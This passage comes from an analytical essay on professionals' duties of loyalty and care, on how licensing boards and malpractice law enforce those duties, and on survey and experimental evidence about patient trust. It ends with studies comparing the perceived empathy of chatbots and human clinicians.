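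The two central rules of the duty are that a fiduciary must not make an unauthorized profit from the position and must not let personal interests conflict with the duty. These rules concern loyalty rather than skill, so a surgeon can follow them and still operate carelessly. A surgeon who sends patients to a clinic he secretly owns is disloyal even if the clinic is excellent.

Doctors have power over vulnerable people, which is a reason to regard them as fiduciaries, but two courts reached opposite conclusions when patients sought access to their own records. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *McInerney v. MacDonald* (1992), Margaret MacDonald had stopped taking thyroid pills on a new doctor's advice and wanted her complete file. The doctor gave her everything except the reports that other doctors had written.

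The court unanimously held that the doctor-patient relationship was fiduciary, and that doctors must act with "utmost good faith and loyalty", which included showing patients their records. One reason it gave was that a patient who cannot see the file may be unable to establish whether the doctor has been loyal. The court added that a relationship can be fiduciary for some purposes and not for others.

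In *Breen v. Williams* (1996), the High Court of Australia held that Ms. Breen had no right to her plastic surgeon's notes, which she wanted for American litigation over silicone breast implants. He had offered to release them if she gave up any claim against him, and later offered a written report instead. An Australian doctor owes patients reasonable care and skill but no general duty of loyalty, and fiduciary duties there only prohibit conduct; they don't require any. Two of the judges rejected even a general promise to act in the patient's "best interests", because it would make doctors liable for treatment that went wrong without any negligence.

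English law is closer to Australia's. In *Sidaway*, Lord Scarman rejected the patient's attempt to class doctors with trustees and lawyers, although he was more sympathetic than his colleagues to patients' right to information.

In the United States, how courts apply fiduciary duty to doctors depends on the state and the issue. The Canadian court in *McInerney* drew support from a 1974 Illinois decision that gave patients access to their medical data on fiduciary grounds. But in *Neade v. Portes* (2000), the Supreme Court of Illinois refused to let a widow sue her husband's doctor for breach of fiduciary duty as well as malpractice, because the first claim duplicated the second. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), by contrast, California's highest court allowed a patient to sue his doctor for concealing plans to profit from the patient's cells.

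Even in Canada, the fiduciary label matters less than *Norberg* might suggest. Only two of the six judges in that case relied on fiduciary duty. Three treated Wynrib's conduct as battery, and Sopinka relied on the professional duty to treat. For the two who used it, the label mainly protected Norberg against Wynrib's attempts to blame her for her own conduct, since they thought such defenses should count for little when a fiduciary raises them.

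A doctor's duty to examine a patient and refer her to someone else comes from the standard of care, which applies in all four countries. Legislation in England, and later in Australia, also gave patients access to their records without relying on the label "fiduciary". It is therefore implausible that Australian and English patients have much less reason than Canadians to rely on their doctors, as an argument based on that label would imply.

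Fiduciary duty also may not cover the most important failure here. A doctor who sends a suicidal patient home without asking any questions may have no conflict of interest and make no secret profit. In Australia, that doctor has been negligent but has not breached a fiduciary duty. Premise 3 is more secure if it refers to the standard of care and treats fiduciary duty as an extra safeguard against self-interest where courts recognize it. Anyone who proposes making AI companies fiduciaries needs to specify which version of the duty they mean.

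### What the professional codes say about compassion

None of these legal duties mentions compassion, but two of the main American codes of ethics do. The first of the American Medical Association's *Principles of Medical Ethics* says a physician shall provide competent care "with compassion and respect for human dignity and rights". The American Nurses Association's *Code of Ethics for Nurses* (2025) begins similarly, saying that a nurse "practices with compassion and respect". The American Counseling Association's code makes it counselors' primary responsibility to respect clients' dignity and promote their welfare, but does not list compassion among its core values.

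The compassion in the profession's first principle describes how a doctor should provide care, and the association introduces its principles as "standards of conduct". Compassion ordinarily includes a feeling, so on a literal reading a doctor who treats patients superbly but feels nothing for them falls short of the principle. A licensing board could apply it to a doctor who mocked a frightened patient, but would have no way to apply it to a kind, competent doctor who was privately bored.

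None of the three codes requires professionals to express concern to patients. The doctors' and nurses' codes name a quality that usually involves feeling, but the specific obligations in all three are about conduct. This is consistent with premise 4, although doctors and nurses have evidently set themselves a higher ideal than the premise needs. The nurses' code also says that a nurse's primary commitment is to the patient, which partly answers the worry raised by Kirton's shipwreck case that a clinician's firmest obligations might be to a hospital or an insurer.

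### When a patient talks about suicide

When a patient tells a nurse, counselor or doctor that she has been thinking about killing herself, the standard of care requires them to find out more, including whether she has a plan and the means to carry it out, and to act in proportion to the danger. The duty to protect in *Tarasoff* adds little here, because it covers people whom the patient threatens. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeals court refused to extend that duty to warning a suicidal patient's parents, but it accepted that the ordinary duty of care can require a psychiatrist to take steps to prevent a suicide.

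Confidentiality rarely prevents such steps. California's psychotherapy privilege does not apply when a patient is dangerous to himself and disclosure is necessary to prevent the harm. The federal privacy rule permits disclosure based on a good-faith belief, according to The Doctors Company's *Mental Health Practitioners*. New York's 2013 law requires a report when patients may endanger themselves.

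Nurses, counselors and doctors differ mainly in what they can do once they are concerned about a patient. A hospital nurse usually can't admit, discharge or medicate the patient on her own authority. Her duty is to assess the danger, keep the patient safe and tell someone who can do more. If that person does nothing, she has to tell someone higher up. In Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital (1965), a young man lost his leg after a cast cut off the circulation. The Supreme Court of Illinois said that nurses who see such a danger must inform the doctor and, if the doctor fails to act, the hospital authorities. The same reasoning applies to a nurse whose warning about a suicidal patient goes unanswered.

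A counselor in private practice may have no colleague nearby to tell, so she has to decide herself whether a safety plan and an earlier appointment are enough or the client needs a hospital. Her code of ethics lets her break confidentiality to protect a client from serious and foreseeable harm. If the client refuses to go to a hospital, the counselor often has to call the police or a crisis team, because many states don't let counselors detain anyone.

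Doctors can do more and so are accountable for more. They can look for a physical cause, prescribe treatment or admit the patient. A 1986 federal law requires hospitals to screen anyone who comes to an emergency department for treatment and to stabilize an emergency, including a psychiatric one. Some doctors can also start an involuntary hold. In California, a hold can last up to 72 hours, and doctors can start one only if the county has designated them or their facility. The therapists in *Tarasoff* had no such designation, so Moore had to ask the police.

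People outside these professions may have no legal duty to a suicidal person, even if they offer counseling. Kenneth Nally killed himself in 1979, aged 24, after pastors at his church had counseled him. His parents sued. In Nally v. Grace Community Church (1988), California's highest court held that the pastors, who were not professional therapists, had no legal duty to refer him to one, regardless of how much they cared about him.

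## How far those duties are enforced

In the United States, several separate bodies enforce the duties of nurses, counselors and doctors. State licensing boards decide who may practice, courts hear claims for compensation, insurers pay most of the awards, and hospitals can dismiss or restrict their own staff.

### Boards, courts and employers

To get a license, an applicant normally has to earn an approved degree, complete some supervised practice and pass an exam. The law reserves certain titles for license holders, so someone who falsely calls herself a registered nurse commits an offense. Some titles aren't protected, though, and in the United Kingdom people with no training have long been free to call themselves counselors.

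After issuing a license, a board mostly waits for complaints. Its staff set aside complaints outside its authority. For the rest, investigators collect the records and usually ask someone from the same profession whether the care met the standard. The professional can settle, or contest the charges at a hearing. The board can reprimand her, limit what she may do, or suspend or revoke her license. If patients seem to be in immediate danger, it can suspend her license before holding a hearing.

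A patient who wants compensation has to make a malpractice claim. American malpractice lawyers usually work for a share of the award, so they turn down cases that would cost more to prove than they are likely to bring in. The professional's insurer normally runs the defense and pays any settlement. An employer can act faster than a board or a court. For example, a hospital can take a nurse off the ward the same day.

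Professionals in trouble could once move to another state and start again with little risk of being found out. To stop this, Congress created the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal register that opened in 1990. Oshel and Steinbrook describe its rules in *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, written for the advocacy group Public Citizen. Boards and hospitals must report certain disciplinary actions, and insurers must report every malpractice payment they make on behalf of an individual practitioner. Hospitals must consult the register when they appoint a doctor and at least every two years afterwards, but patients cannot look anyone up in it.

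In 2024 the register received 11,388 reports of malpractice payments and 39,167 reports of disciplinary and similar actions, according to a law firm's analysis in *Malpractice payouts soaring as cases fall 20%* (Becker's ASC Review). *Which medical profession draws the most fire?* (Becker's ASC Review) attributes 12,655 of the reports to registered nurses and 3,788 to therapists and counselors. The disciplinary figure includes actions by hospitals, health plans and professional societies, so it is much larger than the number of people who lost a license.

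### How many failures they catch

In the classic measurement of what malpractice claims miss, researchers reviewed the records of about 30,000 patients hospitalized in New York in 1984, looking for injuries caused by medical care. *Incidence of adverse events and negligence in hospitalized patients* reports such injuries in 3.7% of hospital stays and attributes 27.6% of them to negligence, so negligence injured roughly one patient in a hundred.

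Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991), in *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence*, matched the records with statewide malpractice claims. Of 280 patients injured by negligence, eight had filed a claim. After weighting, the rate was about 1.5%, with a confidence interval from zero to 3.2%. Statewide totals give a higher ratio of one claim for every 7.6 negligent injuries, but Localio and colleagues warn that this is misleading because most of the claims in their sample concerned events that did not meet their definition of a negligent injury.

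The system does better at sorting the claims that patients do make. In *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006), physicians reviewed 1,452 closed claims from five insurers and found no error in 37% of them. Patients received money in 28% of the claims with an injury but no error, and in 73% of those with an injury due to error. The payment rate rose steadily with the evidence of error, from 19% where there was little or none to 84% where the reviewers were virtually certain. The reviewers knew how each claim had ended, which may have influenced them.

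Even patients who won waited a long time, since the average claim closed five years after the injury. For every dollar of compensation, another 54 cents went on lawyers, experts and other costs.

The same study gives some reason to think the system deals less well with failures like a counselor's. Two reviewers reading the same file agreed much less often about missed or delayed diagnoses than about surgery, and overlooking a client's suicidal intent is more like a missed diagnosis. A client who survives the night after her counselor sends her home may have at most a psychological injury, and only 4% of the claims were about psychological or emotional injuries.

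Successful claims have since become rarer. Paid claims against physicians fell by 75% in 20 years, according to a 2022 article by Studdert and Hall quoted in gutsandgrowth's *Fewer Malpractice Cases Per National Practioner Data Bank* (2022). They suggest that limits on lawsuits contributed, and that patients may be less likely to sue when doctors are open about errors. The fall may not be continuing everywhere. *California medical malpractice statistics* lists 848 payment reports in that state in 2016, 549 in 2021 and 707 in 2025.

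Licensing boards seriously discipline few doctors. Oshel and Steinbrook counted the serious actions, meaning those that clearly affected a doctor's ability to practice, such as revocations, suspensions and restrictions. American medical boards took 1,196 of these actions in 2023, down from 1,489 in 2017. From 2021 to 2023, they averaged 0.81 a year for every 1,000 licensed doctors. At that rate, about 2.4% of doctors would face serious discipline in a 30-year career, if nobody faced it twice.

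The rate was 1.82 in Ohio and 0.17 in neighboring Indiana. Oshel and Steinbrook assume that doctors are equally good in every state and attribute the whole gap to the boards. Their assumption is hard to prove, but a roughly elevenfold difference in doctors' conduct seems less plausible. Pennsylvania's main medical board reported 84 serious actions in 2017 and none in 2023.

Most complaints don't lead to serious action. The Medical Board of California's *Annual Report 2024-2025* records 9,707 complaints, and the board took 94 serious actions in 2023, about one for every hundred complaints. The two figures cover different years, and many complaints may have been trivial or outside the board's powers.

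Boards also seem to act more often on misconduct than on poor care. The Maine Board of Licensure in Medicine's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 13 actions for unprofessional conduct and three for incompetence. In June 2025 the Texas Medical Board (2025) disciplined 24 physicians and listed two of the orders under standard of care, although some of the cases it settled may also have involved care.

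A specific warning from a colleague does not always help. In 2010 a nurse told Michigan's board that the oncologist Farid Fata was harming patients. A year later the state replied that it had found no wrongdoing. Until 2013, Fata kept giving chemotherapy to people who didn't need it. That year his office manager filed a whistleblower lawsuit and federal authorities shut down his practice. He is serving a 45-year sentence.

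### Whether enforcement improves care

The best evidence that licensing can save lives comes from American midwifery between 1900 and 1940, when 22 states began requiring midwives to be licensed. Most women then gave birth at home with a single doctor or midwife in charge, so it is easier to connect deaths with the person responsible than it is in a modern hospital.

*Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compares changes in maternal deaths between states that introduced midwife licensing and states that did not. Licensing reduced these deaths by 7% to 8%. Midwives attended about 40% of births before the First World War, so if the whole benefit went to their patients, deaths among those patients fell by about 18%. Better hygiene could have produced a similar pattern, but Anderson and colleagues checked deaths from sepsis and tetanus unconnected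 with childbirth and found no sign that hygiene explained the fall.

The laws varied. California required a midwife to graduate from a recognized school and pass an examination. Mississippi required neither, but judged applicants on character, cleanliness, intelligence and reputation for calling a doctor in difficult cases. New Jersey and Washington required midwives to send for a doctor if labor became abnormal, which is a duty to take protective action. The study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from such duties and how much from better training or excluding the worst midwives.

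Stricter rules in occupations that already require licenses seem to achieve less. Anderson and colleagues cite research which found that Air Force recruits from the states with the strictest licensing of dentists had no better teeth than other recruits.

The evidence on malpractice law is less encouraging. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies of whether care is better where doctors face a greater risk of lawsuits. Of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no connection and five found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays found evidence of a connection. Most of the 37 studies covered only hospital care, so they provide little evidence about counselors in private practice.

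*Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial published with the review, objects that the review combined subtle legal reforms with other measures of risk, which may have hidden real effects. It adds that doctors understand the law poorly and do not respond to actual differences in their exposure to liability. If so, studies that compare more liability with less could find no effect even if having some liability, rather than none, affects care.

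Changing what the law requires of doctors may work better than changing what they stand to lose. American courts used to judge doctors by the customs of their own area, but 14 states switched to a national standard between 1980 and 1998. NBER's *Medical Malpractice Laws and Health Care Quality* (2014) summarizes a study of hospital deaths, avoidable hospital stays, cancer screening and injuries in childbirth. After the switch, all the measures improved in states where care had been poor, and none changed where it had been good. Low scores often rise toward the average anyway, so how far the result can be trusted depends on how well the comparison with other states allows for that.

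*Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) found no evidence that care got worse when states limited damages or adopted a more lenient standard. In an earlier version of the paper, Frakes and Jena suggest that malpractice law has little effect because it mostly requires doctors to do what other doctors already do.

The most recent review, *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), largely agrees about damages. The review, which a hospital association helped to fund, considers more than 100 pieces of evidence and concludes that limits on awards for pain and suffering generally do not harm patients, although one study found more deaths from medical complications and another found more safety incidents.

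Limiting *joint and several liability* may help. This rule lets a patient collect a whole award from any one of several defendants, however small that defendant's share of the blame. Six findings link limits on the rule to better outcomes in childbirth, three show no effect, and none show harm. One possible explanation is that doctors take more care when they can't leave a richer defendant, such as the hospital, to pay for their mistakes.

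### Mid Staffordshire

At Stafford Hospital in England, run by the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust, licensed staff failed many patients between 2005 and 2009. A public inquiry led by the lawyer Robert Francis reported in 2013 that staff had left patients in soiled bedding, placed water out of their reach and not helped those who could not feed themselves. The trust had cut about 150 posts to save money. Its managers were preoccupied with finances and waiting times, the kind of easily measured targets O'Neill had warned about.

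The nurses and doctors could lose their registrations, and inspectors, health authorities and professional regulators oversaw the hospital. Francis found that these bodies often assumed that checking was somebody else's job, so having several of them added little protection. The national inspectorate investigated only in 2008, after relatives had complained and death rates had looked unusually high. Falsifying records leaves more evidence than ignoring a thirsty patient, and in 2013 the nursing regulator struck off two nurses for falsifying waiting times in the emergency department.

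Howick (2025) says in *AI is beating doctors at empathy* that inquiries into Mid Staffordshire and other British tragedies found that health professionals' lack of empathy contributed to avoidable harm. Once enforcement had failed, patients depended on the staff's motives, which were often too weak to protect them. The scandal shows that licensed professionals can neglect basic duties for years in a hospital that several regulators are supposed to be watching, though one case can't show how common such failures are.

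### Whether so little enforcement can justify reliance

One objection to premise 3 is that nobody should rely on a duty that boards and courts so rarely enforce. If it is still reasonable for patients to rely on professionals, the reason must be something other than enforcement.

Defenders of the premise can answer that a rare penalty still deters if it is large enough. Malpractice payments averaged $433,000 in 2024, and The Doctors Company's *Fewer Physicians Report Being Sued but Medical Malpractice Claim Severity Keeps Rising* reports that the 50 largest verdicts of 2025 averaged $50 million. If 1.5% of negligent injuries lead to a claim and 73% of those claims succeed, about 1.1% of negligent injuries lead to a payment. That is higher than the 0.4% chance that was enough to keep the indifferent counselor with her client in the earlier example.

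But this calculation exaggerates the deterrent. It covers only cases in which someone was injured, and most careless decisions don't injure anyone. It also counts the payment as the professional's own loss, when an insurer usually pays. In Britain's National Health Service, the employer is responsible for damages when hospital staff are negligent. Courtemanche and Garuccio point out that an insured doctor who is sued still loses time and reputation and suffers considerable stress. Lawsuits are also common, and 31% of American physicians have faced a malpractice suit. But patients also sue careful doctors, which weakens the incentive to be careful. These weaknesses in the deterrent, and the finding that limits on damages rarely make care worse, suggest that large payments aren't the main reason professionals act protectively.

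No insurer can replace a lost license, so discipline may deter professionals more than lawsuits do. Researchers could use the differences between Ohio and Indiana to test this, but the ranking compares only how often boards act and doesn't include patient outcomes.

Selection and training have better support, from the evidence on midwives. They also take effect before a patient meets the professional, so they don't depend on anyone catching a failure afterwards. This reply partly defends premise 3, since licensing keeps untrained people out. But it relies on screening people at entry instead of the threat of penalties, so it has the weakness that Arrow's colleague pointed out. A counselor who passed her examinations 20 years ago may still know what to ask a suicidal client but no longer bother to ask.

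She may ask anyway because she has made the profession's norms her own, but the evidence that such norms protect patients is indirect. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied the US military health system, where active-duty patients could not sue over negligent treatment in military hospitals. Their families could sue, as could any patient treated in a civilian hospital. When military hospitals closed, patients had to go elsewhere, so the study could compare similar people with and without the right to sue. The patients who couldn't sue had no measurably worse outcomes.

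Norms would explain this result, but so would other forms of accountability. Military doctors have licenses and commanding officers, and they may treat all patients the way they treat the family members who can sue. The study therefore shows only that doctors can treat patients well even when those patients can't sue. Norms can also deteriorate, as they did at Stafford, where new staff could learn neglect from their colleagues.

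The objection succeeds against a version of premise 3 in which professionals act protectively mainly because they fear penalties. The premise is more plausible if a role makes protective action likely mainly through the people it admits and the habits they learn, while boards, courts and employers deal with some of those who fail.

### Defensive practice

Fear of liability can also lead professionals to protect themselves instead of the patient. Courtemanche and Garuccio distinguish two forms. In *positive* defensive medicine, a doctor provides unnecessary services so that nobody can accuse her of missing something. In *negative* defensive medicine, she avoids risky procedures, even if they might help the patient.

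The military study is evidence that the positive form exists. Inpatient spending was about 5% lower for patients who could not sue, and their outcomes were no worse, so the extra care given to patients who could sue apparently did them little good. In an interview, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, one of the researchers said that much of the difference came from fewer diagnostic tests, and that the effect on American health spending was limited.

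The evidence is evenly balanced on whether fear of lawsuits also leads obstetricians to perform unnecessary caesareans, as many people suspect. Courtemanche and Garuccio count 10 findings that limits on lawsuits reduced caesareans and other intensive procedures in childbirth, 10 that the limits increased them, and 30 of no effect.

Both forms also occur in counseling. A counselor who fears being blamed for a suicide may send a client to the emergency room at any mention of suicidal thoughts, even when a safety plan and an appointment the next morning would help more. The referral looks like protective action and would satisfy most boards, but the client may spend the night in a waiting room and decide to say less next time. Such a referral should not count as protective action in the earlier probability example, so a rise from 30% to 90% in how often unfeeling professionals act could overstate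 the benefit to patients.

The counselor can also refuse to take on anyone who has attempted suicide. This turns away the people who most need her, but it usually does not breach any duty, because she has not accepted them as clients.

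## What patients rely on, according to surveys and experiments

Few patients could list the duties and penalties that back a professional's expressions of concern. Surveys and experiments can still test the descriptive claim that patients accept these expressions without checking them because of what they know or assume about those duties and penalties.

### Ratings of nurses and doctors

In December 2025, 75% of Americans rated nurses' honesty and ethics as high or very high, according to Gallup's *Nurses Continue to Lead in Honesty and Ethics Ratings*. Nurses have ranked first among professions every year but one since 1999. Doctors got 57%, up from the 53% that Advisory Board (2025) gives for the previous poll. Nurses are 14 points below their 2020 peak, and doctors are 20 points below theirs.

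Licensing alone can't explain this ranking. Lawyers and real estate agents also need licenses, and lawyers owe their clients strict fiduciary duties, but more Americans rate both groups' ethics low than high. Military veterans, who have no licensing board, got 67%, more than doctors. Democrats rate nurses 17 points higher than Republicans do, and doctors 16 points higher, although the same boards protect both parties' voters. The poll is only an indirect test, because someone who doubts a surgeon's honesty may still expect her to act in an emergency.

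A much larger survey found a steeper fall in trust. Perlis, Ognyanova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, analyzed answers from 443,455 American adults. The share with "a lot" of trust in physicians and hospitals fell from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024. Part of the fall may come from a change in the question's wording. Until August 2022 it was about trust to handle the pandemic, and afterward about trust to do what is right in general. When 4,001 people answered both versions, their answers were strongly correlated, but that doesn't rule out one version regularly drawing more favorable answers.

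Licensing and malpractice law changed little in those four years, apart from temporary protection against some lawsuits over pandemic care. If trust depended mainly on legal backing, it should not have fallen so far. Perlis and colleagues also used a language model to sort the explanations of 200 people with little or no trust. 35% of them cited financial motives and 27.5% cited poor care or negligence. Weak regulation was not among the main themes. But people who think doctors put money first doubt their loyalty, so some may believe that the duties exist but don't work.

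Survey answers about trust are related to behavior. People who reported a lot of trust had about five times the odds of being vaccinated against COVID-19 as people who reported none, after adjustment for age, income and other characteristics.

### What the public knows about oversight

Most Americans know that doctors need a license, but many don't know who issues or revokes it. *National Survey Shows Most Americans Are Uninformed About State Medical Boards* (AbuDagga, 2020) describes a 2018 Harris Poll in which 49% of adults knew that state medical boards license and regulate doctors. Another 36% named other bodies, such as the American Medical Association. Only 27% knew how to find out whether a doctor had ever faced discipline.

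Later American surveys about health licensing boards in general had similar results. *In the Public Eye*, published by the Federation of State Boards of Physical Therapy, reports that 60% of respondents in one survey and 70% in another were unfamiliar with what the boards do. After reading a description, 92% called them valuable. Among people who had experienced bias or poor care, only 10% to 15% had contacted a board, which is close to the 10% chance of a complaint assumed in the earlier example about penalties for counselors' failures. The most common reason for not contacting a board was the belief that it would make no difference.

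The best support for the descriptive claim comes from Britain, where the General Medical Council's *Public Confidence Thresholds Research* (2026) surveyed 2,018 people about the council, which regulates doctors. Two-thirds had heard of it, and only 14% of those knew a great deal or quite a lot about its role. Yet 79% of all respondents were confident that it would take action against doctors whose behavior fell seriously below professional standards. Only about one respondent in ten knew much about the council, so at least 69% were confident without knowing much.

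Focus groups for the same research suggest how this is possible. Participants presumed that somebody oversees doctors but had little idea how. A man in Cheltenham imagined that doctors are regularly assessed and that someone deals with any problems. He suspected that this gave him some confidence, but added that "it is still an assumption". Other participants mentioned doctors' long training and the experiences they and their families had had.

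The descriptive claim could hold even if patients only vaguely assume that someone checks and know nothing about boards or lawsuits. But the survey can't show how much they rely on that assumption. It named the regulator as its sponsor and asked people whether they agreed with favorable statements, which tends to produce agreement.

In the General Medical Council's *GMC's perception survey published*, 83% of patients and the public were confident in its regulation of doctors, compared with 44% of doctors. Doctors know more about how the regulator works, but they also have more to fear from it.

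In a British poll taken when regulators were about to introduce regular checks on whether doctors were still fit to practice, more than two-thirds of patients said the checks would give them more confidence in their doctor (Clinical Services Journal, *Checks on doctors supported by patients*). But 86% were already confident in the skills and knowledge of the last doctor they had seen, and people do not always predict accurately what would change their minds.

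There is better evidence in how people act when they see proof of a license. "Consumer Protection in an Online World" (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) examined a website where people hire plumbers, painters and other home-service workers. The site displayed a worker's license only after verifying it, so the same worker appeared first without the license and then with it. Displaying the license made little difference to whom customers hired, while reviews and prices mattered a great deal. Customers may have assumed that everyone on the site had a license, and a plumber's work is easier to judge than a counselor's. Still, the finding suggests that people pay little attention to formal backing when they can see earlier customers' reviews.

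### Trust in one's own clinician

A patient can trust a doctor because of what she knows about him or because of what she believes about doctors in general. In *Trust in Physicians and Medical Institutions*, Hall, Dugan and colleagues (2001) reviewed research on both kinds of trust and concluded that little was known about what influences either kind or what effects they have. The distinction matters here because role duties and accountability come with the profession, whereas a patient learns about a particular doctor's manner and record from experience.

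*Trust in the Medical Profession* (Hall, Camacho and colleagues, 2002) reports interviews with 502 Americans who had a regular doctor or other clinician, and had typically been seeing them for six years. Respondents trusted doctors in general substantially less than their own doctor, and the two kinds of trust were only moderately correlated. *Trust in the Healthcare System and Physicians in Croatia* (Nikodem, Ćurković and Borovečki, 2022) also found less trust in physicians in general, with 65.6% of respondents reporting high or very high trust in them, compared with 78.3% for their own family physician. The figure for the health system was 58.7%.

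A board has the same powers over a patient's own doctor as over any other doctor, so those powers can't explain why patients trust their own doctor more. Experience with that doctor is the obvious explanation, but patients may also leave doctors they distrust, leaving only the satisfied ones.

Backing may matter more at a first meeting. Hall and colleagues point out that doctors need new patients to trust them almost at once. These patients know practically nothing about the doctor, so they have to depend on what they think of doctors in general. *Trust, medical expertise and humaneness*, a study of people with cancer, lists licensing among the structures that maintain this general trust, along with certified treatment centers and published hospital reports. A person who goes to an emergency room in a suicidal crisis usually meets a stranger, so the descriptive claim is most likely to be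 true in the kind of case that matters most here.

For their questionnaire, Hall and colleagues tested 25 statements, including one that doctors care about their patients' health as much as the patients do, and others about competence, honesty and confidentiality. Patients who thought doctors cared also tended to think them skilled and truthful. A single underlying attitude accounted for most of the pattern in the responses, although the researchers had expected answers about caring and competence to form separate groups. None of the statements mentioned licenses, complaints or lawsuits, so the questionnaire can't measure how much those contribute to that attitude.

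### Manner and malpractice claims

According to Premise 1, patients rarely try to check whether a professional's concern is real. They may seldom ask, but they do react to how the professional behaves.

Wendy Levinson and colleagues recorded routine visits to 59 primary care doctors and 65 surgeons for "Physician-Patient Communication" (1997). Some of these doctors had never faced a malpractice claim, and the rest had faced at least two. In primary care, the doctors without claims laughed more, told patients more about what to expect, and more often asked for their opinions and checked that they had understood. Their visits averaged 18.3 minutes, compared with 15 for the doctors with claims. None of these differences appeared among the surgeons.

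Nalini Ambady and colleagues returned to the surgeons' recordings for "Surgeons' Tone of Voice" (2002). They took a few ten-second clips of each surgeon talking to patients and filtered some so that listeners could hear the tone but not the words. The listeners did not know which surgeons had faced claims. Surgeons who sounded more dominant were more likely to have faced claims, with odds about 2.7 times as high for each step on the rating scale. Those who sounded more concerned were less likely to, but this result was of borderline statistical significance.

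Both studies examined past claims, so any coldness in the doctors may have resulted from being sued. Neither study measured what the doctors felt, and the listeners could not have told whether a surgeon who sounded concerned was concerned or just good at surface acting.

If a surgeon's manner does affect whether he gets sued, it also affects the accountability that backs his expressions of concern. An injured patient may call a lawyer if she found her surgeon arrogant but put the injury down to bad luck if she liked him. In the earlier model, sounding concerned would then lower p, the chance of being penalized for a given mistake. Displayed concern would weaken the enforcement that is supposed to make it reliable. This problem is worse for a speaker who always sounds warm, as most chatbots do.

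### Chatbots' displays and the Therabot trial

Written replies from chatbots often seem more caring than those from professionals. In *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025) found 15 studies that compared the two on real patients' questions. Chatbots got significantly higher empathy ratings in 13 of them, and dermatologists did better in the other two. In a pooled analysis of 13 studies, ChatGPT's ratings averaged 0.87 standard deviations higher, or about two points on a ten-point scale.

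The size of the advantage varied enormously between studies. Four studies took their human replies from Reddit, where professionals answer strangers' health questions for free and have little reason to write at length. Fourteen of the 15 studies used unvalidated measures, often a single question about how empathetic a reply was. The pooled studies tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, so current models may well do better. But the raters judged only text, and none of them had asked the questions themselves, so they had nothing at stake if no help followed a warm reply.

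"Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment" (Michael Heinz and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of Therabot, a chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College. They recruited 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder, gave 106 of them access for four weeks, and put the others on a waiting list. Among people with depression, scores on a standard 27-point scale fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 without it.

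*Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in a psychiatry journal, notes that participants also reported a *therapeutic alliance* with Therabot similar to that with a human therapist. A therapeutic alliance is the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on goals. The editorial calls the similarity "unnerving" because it suggests that a therapist's effort to connect with patients may be replaceable. The trial had no group treated by human therapists, so the comparison used typical scores from human therapy.

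Alliance questionnaires usually measure whether the therapist seems to like, respect and care about the client, not whether the client expects anyone to send help, so a high score doesn't mean that participants expected Therabot to protect them. Staff also monitored Therabot's conversations and stepped in 15 times because of safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. The trial therefore shows that people can form a bond with a chatbot that clinical researchers supervise, but not how they would fare with an unsupervised one.

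### What an AI label takes away

The studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed mostly hid who had written each reply. People value a reply less when they are told it came from AI, an effect that the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* calls the "AI penalty".

In "AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact" (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak asked participants to describe a difficult situation. Each participant received a reply from either an AI system or another person, with a label that sometimes misstated who wrote it. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did. But people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI, regardless of who wrote it.

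Rubin and colleagues ran nine studies with 6,282 participants for "Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy" (2025). AI wrote all the replies, which differed only in whether they were labeled as human or AI. When participants thought a human had written a reply, they rated it as more empathic and supportive and felt better after reading it. The label mattered most for replies that emphasized sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. Participants also gave lower ratings when they suspected that the supposed human had used AI.

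People could be missing feeling, effort or someone accountable for the reply. A lack of feeling most easily explains the pattern in the nine studies, because the label hurt replies most when they claimed to feel something. Users interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* reasoned similarly. They were willing to grant that a chatbot understood and helped them, but denied that it cared.

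The Association for Psychological Science offers effort as an explanation. A friend who listens for an hour gives up that hour, while a chatbot gives up nothing by being patient. This would also explain why people valued a human reply less when they suspected AI had helped with it. But Rubin and colleagues found the penalty whether replies arrived quickly or slowly. If effort were the reason, waiting time should matter, provided that people treat a slow reply as a sign of work.

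The argument here would be stronger if participants rated AI messages lower because AI lacks accountability, but these experiments give that explanation little support. The supposed human writers were strangers, not licensed professionals, so they owed participants no duty of care and could not be reported to a board. The human label still raised ratings. Ratings also fell when participants suspected that a person had used AI to help write a message, although that person is just as answerable for it.

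Accountability may still matter to patients. The participants wrote about their own troubles to somebody they would never meet, and researchers asked how heard or supported they felt. A patient deciding whether to go home after telling a counselor about suicidal thoughts needs to know whether anyone will follow up. People could value feeling in a message of sympathy but, when promised help, want someone to be responsible for providing it.

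Some users do mention backing when they have something to lose. One participant in the interview study contrasted chatbots with health professionals, who are "bound by medical laws" to keep information safe. Another said he would be much more confident if an independent watchdog verified that a company really deletes conversations. Both concerns were about privacy, and most of the 21 participants took no steps to protect themselves. Almost all had told chatbots more when the replies seemed empathic.

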